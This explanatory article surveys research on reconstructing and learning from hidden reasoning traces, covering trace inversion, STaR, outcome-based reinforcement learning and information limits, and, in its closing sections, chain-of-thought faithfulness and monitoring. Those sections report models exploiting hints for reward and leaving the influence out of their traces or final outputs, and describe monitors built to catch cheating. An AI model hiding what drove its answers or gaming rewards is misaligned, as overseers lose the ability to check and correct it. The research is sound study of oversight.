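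Cost is unlikely to deter anyone, since Zhang and colleagues paid about $70 for 10,000 responses from GPT-5 mini. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 responses to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000, though its coding got slightly worse. Inversion also avoids antidistillation sampling and similar defences, because it doesn't use the visible trace.

### Tests by other researchers

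Lu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both ran trace inversion as a rival to methods of their own, and both report scores for an untouched student. Since they and Zhang and colleagues all used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their results on the 500 MATH problems are easy to compare:

| Test | Teacher | Untouched | Trained on visible outputs | Trained on inverted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 71.2 | 61.0 | 66.4 without summaries, 71.8 with |
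| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 25.5 | 72.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 71.0 | 25.4 | 71.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9 | 72.1 | 75.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 77.4 |

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence for trace inversion. They used newer teachers, and inverted traces improved both Qwen and Llama on all four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in coding. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score, for example, rose from 29.1% to about 40%.

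The same experiments show that an imitator might not need an inversion model. When Yu and colleagues asked the teacher to explain all its steps and trained Qwen on the explanations, Qwen scored 75.3% and 76.1% on MATH-500, close to its scores with inverted traces. Their own method, which asks the teacher about each step separately and tells it to derive the step afresh and correct any mistakes, beat trace inversion in 15 of 16 comparisons. Stopping users from asking for a thorough explanation would be much harder for a provider than hiding the trace.

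Lu and colleagues found a more uneven effect. With inverted traces, Qwen scored about the same on MATH500 and rose from 2.2% to 20.0% on the 2025 AIME, though that gain is only about five of the 30 problems. On the mathematics questions in JEEBench, its score fell from 32.2% to 23.9% with one teacher and 19.9% with the other. Its coding score fell from 15.8% to as low as 2.6%.

The worst result is in Wang (2026), *TraceForge*, which used a different student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 5,000 examples from coding agents. After training on traces inverted from the outputs of GPT-6.1 Sol, the student solved 3.7% of HumanEval+ and 6.6% of MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. Wang found that it repeated sentences and derived the same result over and over. It had scored 22.0% and 42.6% earlier in training, so the final scores are low mostly because the model had stopped working properly.

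Yet Wang's results support the broader claim, because TraceForge also rebuilds the trace from the output. Its inversion model learns from traces by the student's own model family. A second model, the critic, learns to tell the inversion model's traces from genuine ones, which pushes the inversion model to write more convincing traces. Training on these traces with the same GPT outputs brought the student to 59.2% and 60.1%. So a poor result for one inversion model is weak evidence that a better one would also do poorly.

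### Learning from several surrogates

An inversion model trained on one surrogate learns that one model's habits. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used four surrogates and trained a single inversion model to infer from the final output which habits likely produced it.

For each question and output, they paired the surrogate's real trace, $z^+$, with a substitute, $z^-$, that another model had written for the same output. The inversion model $R_\theta$, which starts out as $R_0$, then learns to prefer the real one by reducing

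$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{R_\theta(z^+\mid x,y)}{R_0(z^+\mid x,y)}-\log\frac{R_\theta(z^-\mid x,y)}{R_0(z^-\mid x,y)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when the real trace becomes more likely relative to the substitute. Both traces fit the same question and output, so the model must learn subtler differences in how the surrogates reason.

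Shen and colleagues report that a small student trained on these traces matched or outperformed one trained on the teacher's real traces on several benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, the student scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 than a student trained on final outputs alone. Part of that gap may arise because training on final outputs alone lowered the other student's scores, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Each score comes from a single run.

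### Why a synthesized trace can beat a real one

A guess at the teacher's reasoning could teach a student better than the reasoning itself, and one explanation is denoising. Real traces contain slips, repetition and dead ends, and a student trained to copy every token learns those too. An inversion model that is given the final output can write a cleaner path to it.

There is good evidence that a cleaner reasoning trace can be worse training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of traces for the same 935 mathematics problems, one given only the problem and the other also given the correct answer and a request to reach it. They discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on traces written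 without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, and the other scored 78.9%.

The harmful traces tended to state the answer early and then justify it. When Lee and colleagues deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in these traces, the student recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points it had lost. They also checked for broken output, which would have been useful for the near-zero baselines above. The worse student gave no readable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the better one, but it was still 9.5 points behind on the problems that both finished.

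Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe the problem as a mismatch between training and use. The trace comes from a model that was given the answer, while the student model will have to reason without it. They found that telling the first model not to reveal the answer doesn't help, because fewer of the answer's words then appear in the trace but the answer has more influence on the choice of each token.

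These findings are evidence against careless inversion more than against inversion in general. Lee and colleagues found that most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer. With more neutral instructions, showing it the answer lowered scores by only about a point. Bayes' rule also gives a reason to think that conditioning on the answer needn't be harmful. If a model generates traces without seeing the answer $y^*$, and a researcher keeps those that reach it, the kept traces are samples from the posterior, $p(z\mid x,y^*)$. Lee and colleagues made their good traces this way. An inversion model trains on traces that a surrogate wrote before it had an answer, so a perfect one would reproduce the surrogate's searching and backtracking. An imperfect one may instead copy the answer from its input, and Wang observed that inverted traces often restated the answer instead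 of deriving it.

Another explanation is that students learn more easily from a familiar style. Wang trained the same student on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, once with what the paper calls Fable's real traces and once with traces in the style of the student's own family. The student scored 68.3% with the familiar traces and 64.6% with Fable's on HumanEval+, and 59.5% and 52.4% on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ lead is only six problems out of 164, and the student with Fable's traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and rose again during its single training run. The MBPP+ lead is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint.

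The real traces that Wang compared with synthesized ones may have been only summaries, because they come from a public collection of coding sessions and Anthropic's interface normally returns a summary at most. The paper also advertises a service that supplies traces in the student's style, which is another reason to want an independent test.

Familiarity may have helped Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student too, since their inversion model started from the same Qwen model. In the experiment with GPT-5 mini, switching from R1's own traces to inverted ones lowered Qwen's MATH500 score by 2.2 points and Llama's by 12.0. But with R1 as both teacher and surrogate, the two students' scores fell by about the same amount, so familiarity with the style can't be the only factor.

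Zhang and colleagues answer doubts about a synthesized trace's accuracy by arguing that it doesn't matter in practice. Nobody outside the provider can check the trace against the hidden one, and an imitator only needs the student to improve. That is a fair reply if the aim is to acquire the skill, but it makes "stealing" a less apt word, because it is hard to say what the imitator has taken from the teacher when a surrogate's own traces teach just as well.

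Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, move even further from the teacher's trace by starting from the student's own attempts at questions that require combining facts from several documents. Another model corrects the attempts, and a frozen copy of the student picks the versions that best help it reach the known answer. The trained student scored 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark it had not trained on, compared with 51.6% before training and 47.9% after training on answers alone.

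## The case that answers suffice because the learner can find its own path

Li and colleagues' student started from its own attempts, but another model still corrected them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a good base model, one trained only to predict text, can learn to reason without such help, given only hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. DeepSeek also suspected that human-written solutions limit a model, since people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts. If this is right, hiding a teacher's reasoning trace does little to prevent imitation. An imitator without an answer key could use the teacher's final answers as one.

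### STaR

The idea is older than reasoning models. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, began with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and thousands of questions with known answers. They also wrote a few worked examples to show the model what a trace looks like. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every question.
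2. A program keeps the traces that end in the correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a trace that leads to it. They call this rationalization. If the new trace reaches the answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as though the model had thought of it unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all these traces, and the improved model begins the next round.

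On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR without rationalization, and 72.5% with rationalization included. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. On GSM8K, the three GPT-J scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%, so rationalization added very little.

Rationalization is meant to stop the model from getting stuck, because without it a question the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to training. It mattered most on addition problems. Without it, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. With it, the model learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

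### Sampling from the posterior

STaR's second step is the same filter Lee and colleagues used. If the attempts were random, it would give samples from the posterior. In 100 attempts at 15 × 12, the toy model would fail about 16 times, and discarding those leaves the two valid routes with the 68% and 32% shares shown in the earlier table.

STaR only approximates this. It takes the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so it would probably produce the same reasoning every time. Rationalization departs further from the posterior, because the reasoning a model writes when given the answer can differ from what it would have written to find it.

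Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, started from the posterior instead. Assume that the trace settles the answer, so that $p(y^*\mid x,z)$ is either 1 or 0. Then

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z\mid x,y^*)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

To make the right answer more likely, the trainer should draw traces from the posterior and make those more likely. STaR roughly maximizes $p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ rather than its logarithm, so its gradient is the gradient of the logarithm multiplied by $p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. The extra factor gives hard questions very little weight. A question the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets 1/840 of the weight of one it solves 84% of the time.

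Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, stores one trace for each question. Each time a question comes up, the current model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Otherwise the model trains on the stored trace again, provided that trace was correct. The model can therefore keep learning from a hard question even when its latest attempt fails. The full version also pushes the model away from failed attempts, which makes the updates less noisy.

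Phan and colleagues compared the methods on Google's PaLM 2. They left the model itself unchanged and tuned a set of numbers placed before the prompt. Across 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7%, STaR 53.5%, and training on human-written solutions 58.6%. Plain filtering, with several random attempts per question, scored highest on GSM8K at 77.9%.

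The low score for human solutions is good early evidence that a learner can do better by finding its own path. Phan and colleagues suggest that when a model imitates a written solution, most of the effort goes into matching the wording, because specifying how someone phrased an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

### From R1-Zero to a trillion parameters

DeepSeek applied the idea at scale with R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program gave credit for a correct answer and for putting the trace and answer in the right format. Nothing graded the reasoning. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

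$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training uses an attempt's score to make every token in it more or less likely.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its traces grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. The finished R1, which also trained on thousands of example traces, scored 79.8%, only about two points higher. Much of the extra work went into making the model useful for other tasks and its traces readable, since R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in the same trace.

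R1-Zero may not have been entirely self-taught. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately. To check whether the method depends on such exposure, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so couldn't have learned from a reasoning model's traces. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. So the method works without such exposure, though we can't tell from a 7B model how much exposure helped R1-Zero.

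In the strongest result from 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model without any human-written traces. It scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after one stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers then collected its shortest correct traces, had the model cut the redundant parts, and retrained the base model on the shortened traces, much as in STaR. After more reinforcement learning, it scored 92.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.3%, and it led by more on the February 2026 HMMT, another mathematics competition, where it scored 96.7% and the trillion-parameter model scored 78.1%.

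Reinforcement learning has worked less well on smaller models. DeepSeek's first attempts, with 7B and 16B models, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A 32B Qwen model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while one trained on R1's traces reached 72.6%. This is a strong reason for a developer who can't afford a very large model to obtain someone else's traces.

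However, the model doesn't strictly need to be large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports large gains from outcome rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions using a search tool. How often the model succeeds before training matters more directly than its size.

### When every attempt fails

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

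$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Attempts needed for the same chance as the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 168 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,685 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | about 1.7 million |

When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, and GRPO needs differences in reward for the model to learn. With a thousand problems that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, it would learn nothing from about 984 of them on each pass. More attempts help, but if each takes 10,000 tokens, 1,685 attempts use about 17 million tokens on a single problem. Theorists have constructed some tasks that are far worse.

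An average success rate can hide this difficulty. A model that scores 30% might solve every problem about 30% of the time, which would be ideal for training, or it might always solve the same 30% of problems and never the rest, which would be useless. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found something close to the second case. After training on 1,200 correct demonstrations, their model scored 78.5% on the harder test questions, and most of its remaining errors were the same on every attempt. Reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. Without the demonstrations, 15 steps of reinforcement learning raised the base model's score only from 31.1% to 31.4%, though 15 steps is a very short run compared with R1-Zero's.

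The usual remedy is to start with easier problems, so that the harder ones are within reach when they come up. Tang and colleagues did this, and STaR's progress from shorter sums to longer ones worked in much the same way. Failed attempts can also be useful. *LatentRevise* (2026) revises them into correct traces and reports that training on them improves mathematical reasoning.

### New skills or better odds

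An imitator also needs to know whether outcome training can teach a model something it couldn't do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current methods mostly don't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

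An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and training raises the success rate on A to 90% but reduces the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will never solve B.

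Some of the successes at large $k$ could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. For the base model, 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems had at least one sound trace. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing the tests by luck is much harder.

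Later experiments mostly support the view that training improves the odds of success more than it adds skills. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points and found that most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more consistently. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions. But the starting models were all reasoning models already, so they may have had less left to discover.

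Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@k falls at large $k$ but attribute the fall to wasted training on problems the model can already solve. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, their model's single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell.

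Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 times with 77% probability. A second experiment is therefore more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed on all eight attempts, using a version of the algorithm that pushes the model away from wrong attempts even when there are no right ones. This raised pass@256 above the base model's score on the harder benchmarks. It also shows that, under some training rules, a model can learn from a group of attempts that all failed.

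Other results don't fully support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised a 1B model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, because it could solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts before training. But that figure also rose, to 96.9%, while Yue and colleagues' account would lead us to expect a fall. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4B model's AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling more heavily from the base model's most likely outputs didn't consistently reproduce that gain, so making those outputs even more likely can't fully explain it.

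Tang and colleagues think an early phase of discovery comes before a long phase of sharpening. This seems plausible, and it would help explain why short runs on small models rarely show anything new.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model could "already" solve anything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. For someone who asks a question once, going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten is as good as a new skill. The distinction between a new skill and a more reliable old one matters more to an imitator whose base model practically never finds some technique, because that imitator needs outside help. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, which supports the labs' view that traces can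 supply what practice alone doesn't.

### Right answers by wrong routes

Outcome supervision rewards bad traces more often when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model uses a sound method on 2% of attempts and guesses on the rest. If the question has five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 91% of the traces that reach the right answer are guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 95% of the traces that reach it are sound. This is one reason competition mathematics suits outcome training better than multiple-choice tests do.

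Pure guessing tends to disappear over rounds of training, even when questions have only five options. If the model reproduces the mix of traces it trains on, the share of sound attempts rises from 2% to 9% after one round, 34% after two and 72% after three, because the sound method passes every time and guessing passes only one time in five. A flawed method that is nearly always right is much harder to remove, because the answers barely distinguish it from a sound one. Feedback on each step could distinguish them, but it is more expensive.

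Zelikman and colleagues saw several kinds of bad reasoning survive the filter. On CommonsenseQA, the model sometimes asserted, without explaining why, that the answer must have a certain property, that one option had it, and that this option was therefore correct. When they made the model's attempts more random to collect more successes, more bad traces reached the right answer, and in arithmetic the working became nonsense. Still, when human judges compared traces that had all reached the right answer, they were 30% more likely to rank STaR's above the untrained model's, so the filter did improve the reasoning somewhat.

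Rationalization weakens the filter, because a model that knows the answer can end with it even if its working doesn't support it. Phan and colleagues saw this when they trained a second model to write traces from the question and the answer. It learned to write an ordinary attempt and then paste in the correct answer, even if the working had led somewhere else. Its text differed from what the main model would have written unaided by about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over all of the working, and 42.5 nats in the final answer. This makes it less surprising that Lee and colleagues found that students learn badly from traces written towards a known answer.

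Even a sound method may not carry over to new kinds of problem. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy on their training tasks but fell back on a brittle substitute in unfamiliar domains. Bangera and Gupta looked for a more general improvement by planting mistakes in worked problems and training simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The model became slightly better at reaching right answers over the course of its training, but the classifiers showed no clear improvement. Their scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

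## How much of a trace the output determines

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much of the teacher's hidden trace an outsider can recover, whether by trace inversion or by any better method someone might invent. Students' scores don't measure how much is recoverable.

### The most an answer can carry

The limit depends on entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among a thousand equally likely numbers has about 10, because $\log_2 1000\approx 9.97$. Write $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ for the question, trace and output as random quantities. Someone who knows only the question has uncertainty $H(Z\mid X)$ about the trace, and seeing the output reduces it to $H(Z\mid X,Y)$. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that the output carries about the trace:

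$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=H(Z\mid X)-H(Z\mid X,Y)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetrical, so the output carries as much information about the trace as the trace does about the output. Since $H(Y\mid X,Z)$ can't be negative,

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)\le H(Y\mid X)$$

An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, therefore carries at most about 10 bits about the trace.

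A long trace contains far more than that, because the uncertainty of its tokens adds up:

$$H(Z\mid X)=\sum_t H(Z_t\mid X,Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1})$$

R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If each token carries half a bit on average, a trace of that length contains about 3,100 bits. A three-digit answer could supply at most about 10 bits, or 0.3% of what an outsider would need to reproduce the trace.

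Half a bit per token is only an assumption, but the average is probably low. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in Qwen3-8B's traces were highly predictable. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examined 45.9 million tokens from models distilled from R1, and the most predictable 60% added almost nothing to the total entropy. The unpredictable tokens were mainly transition words, where the reasoning may take a new direction. Even at a twentieth of a bit per token, R1's average trace would hold about 300 bits, 30 times as many as the answer.

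A more accurate teacher's answers reveal less about its traces. If a model is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 999 numbers, its answer has only about 1.5 bits of entropy. If it is always right, the answer has no entropy, and an observer who could already solve the problem would learn nothing about the trace from it. In the toy example of 15 × 12, the observer starts with 1.30 bits of uncertainty about which of the three possible traces the model used, and learning whether it answered 180 removes 0.32 bits on average. A wrong answer can be more informative. For example, an answer of 152 would be strong evidence for the trace that multiplies by 10 and then adds 2.

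These calculations assume that the observer knows the teacher's probabilities. For an imitator who can't solve the problem, the answer is very useful for rejecting bad attempts, as in STaR, but a trace that reaches the right answer may differ from the teacher's.

The limit also counts every choice of wording as part of the trace. Identifying which of two equally likely methods the model used takes only one bit, so even a short output could reveal the method, although in the toy example the correct answer alone revealed very little about it.

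### Worked solutions and summaries

Users often see much more than a number. Zhang and colleagues publish an example in which GPT-5.4 mini has to find the $k$ that makes two vectors parallel. In what they call its final answer, the model writes out both vectors, sets their components in proportion and solves the resulting equation to get $k=-1/3$. A reader can see a complete method there without an inversion model. The summary of the hidden trace contains less mathematics than the answer because it mostly lists planned steps.

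The table applies the same half-bit assumption to longer outputs. The summary length is the median for GPT-5.4 mini, and the 200-token solution is an invented example.

| What the user sees | Most it can carry about the trace |
|---|---|
| A choice among five options | 2.3 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 bits |
| A written solution of 200 tokens | 100 bits |
| A summary of 592 tokens | about 300 bits |
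| The whole trace, at R1's average length | about 3,100 bits |

A written solution probably carries less information about the trace than its maximum, because the model chooses some of the wording after the trace ends. A summary should come closer to its maximum, since another model writes it from the trace. GPT-5.4 mini's traces are typically about 4.2 times as long as the summaries. Zhang and colleagues could calculate this ratio because the interface reports the number of hidden tokens in each trace for billing.

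Even with a summary, most of a reconstructed trace has to come from the question and from knowledge of how reasoning models write. For one algebra problem, R1's real trace and the synthesized one both open with "Okay, so I have this problem here" and then restate the question. The inversion model could have written this opening without the answer.

### Overlap with real traces

With R1 as the teacher, Zhang and colleagues could compare the synthesized traces with the originals. Their main measure of overlap, token F1, combines precision (the share of the synthesized trace's tokens that appear in the original) and recall (the share of the original's tokens that appear in the synthesized trace). ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both traces, allowing gaps. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

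| Source of the synthesized trace | Token F1, output only | Token F1, output and summary | ROUGE-L, output only | ROUGE-L, output and summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with a prompt and no training | 37.6 | 35.4 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Inversion model, weak surrogate | 49.0 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 24.8 |
| Inversion model, R1 as surrogate | 57.1 | 64.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

The paper reports 58.0 in its text but 64.4 in its table, so summaries may help less than they appear to when R1 is the surrogate.

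Much of the gap between prompting and inversion arises because the prompted traces are far too short. Without summaries, they score 28.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. A text of their average length can score only about 29 against a typical R1 trace, even if every word of it appears in that trace. Most of the words in the prompted traces therefore also appear in the R1 traces.

None of these metrics measures whether the reasoning is correct. "15 × 10 = 150, so add 2" and "15 × 10 = 150, so add 30" differ by a single number, but only the second is correct. Two correct traces can also have low overlap because they word the same steps differently. Zhang and colleagues add that overlap may understate how much summaries improve a trace's coherence.

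The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much two genuine traces overlap. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 answer the same competition problems ten times each. On the same 100-point scale, pairs of traces by the same model on the same problem scored about 60 on ROUGE-1 and 20 on ROUGE-L. Fewer than 2% of the distinct five-word sequences in either trace appeared in both.

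Inverted traces therefore match R1's real ones in word order about as well as one real trace from these other models matches another. The comparison is rough because the models and problems are different. But if R1 behaves similarly, running it a second time, without using the original outputs, would produce traces that overlap with the originals about as much as the inverted ones do.

Zhang and colleagues don't report an overlap baseline that uses only the question. Even their prompted model sees the output, so the scores can't show how much the output contributes. The missing comparison could come from running R1 twice on each question, or from training a second inversion model without the outputs and measuring how much worse it predicts the surrogate's traces. If both models were perfect, the difference in their losses would equal $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ for the surrogate.

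### What a written response adds

Shen and colleagues came closest to that comparison by keeping the question and final answer the same and changing only the written response. For example, their inversion model reconstructed Kimi's trace for a MATH-500 problem twice, once from Kimi's own response and once from another model's response that reached the same answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged which reconstruction was closer to Kimi's real trace, without being told which response each came from.

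The reconstruction from the model's own response won between 57% and 65% of the time, with ties counting as half, where chance would give 50%. It also won 61% of the time for MiMo, a model family that the inversion model was not trained on. So a written response carries information about the trace beyond the answer, though the effect is modest.

This information may not be about the reasoning. The judge considered phrasing and notation as well as strategy, and Shen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't isolate the cues responsible. A response might help merely by showing which model family wrote it, which provides at most 2.3 bits with five families. A harder test would use two runs in which the same model solved a problem by different methods, and check whether the judge could match each response to its own trace.

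### What a synthesized trace can tell an overseer

Someone who wants to check a model's conduct needs to know what happened in a particular run, and here trace inversion has a basic limitation. The inversion model's only evidence about that run is the question $X$, the output $Y$ and any summary $S$, so the synthesized trace, $\hat Z$, satisfies

$$I(Z;\hat Z\mid X,Y,S)=0$$

A synthesized trace gives an overseer no evidence about the run beyond what the question, output and summary already contain, although it may spell out implications that they would have missed. For example, when the toy model outputs "150 + 30 = 180", a good inversion model will nearly always write a trace that splits the 12. That trace is wrong in the 3% of cases where the model doubled and halved instead, and unusual runs like these are often the ones an overseer most wants to find.

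### Whether real traces mention what changed the answer

Even the real trace may leave out what an overseer needs. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace shows the hint's influence. They call a trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

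Anthropic's researchers ran such a test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so in its traces in under 2% of cases.

Young then tried the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found a much wider range of faithfulness rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Low faithfulness is evidently not common to all reasoning models, so one model's rate is weak evidence about another's.

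Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. Any verbal account must compress what happens inside the network, so an omission may mean only that the account is incomplete. They found that larger inference budgets raised mentions of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the trace even when the trace didn't mention it.

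This is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of honest traces. But an overseer still can't act on an influence that the trace doesn't mention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that anyone relying on one should first verify its faithfulness. They still recommend using traces for monitoring.

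### What the final output leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared traces with final outputs directly, using the same 12 models. In 10,506 cases a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured, and Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and output | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
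| Output only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Such words appeared in the trace in 88% of cases and in the output in 33%. The rates varied greatly between models. None of gpt-oss-120B's 819 outputs contained them, though 93% of its traces did. Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the output in only about a fifth of cases. Models fairly often disclosed deferring to a professor, but less often disclosed using information that the prompt described as leaked or unauthorized.

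Searching for words is a crude way to find an admission. Words on the list such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" could easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens, which would exaggerate the gap. For the hint about a professor, about 97% of traces contained relevant words, but the judging method in *Lie to Me* counted only 53.9% as acknowledging the influence. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. Some models may also have reached the hinted answer through their own mistakes, which could account for part of the last row.

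Suppose an inversion model writes the missing traces. When the output omitted the hint, the real trace contained the relevant words 82% of the time, so an inversion model that always mentioned the hint would be right in 82% of these cases. It wouldn't help the overseer distinguish those cases from the other 18%, and the overseer could have made the same guess from the prompt and the answer.

### Monitors with and without the trace

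In practice, the overseer is often another language model, called a monitor, that looks for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

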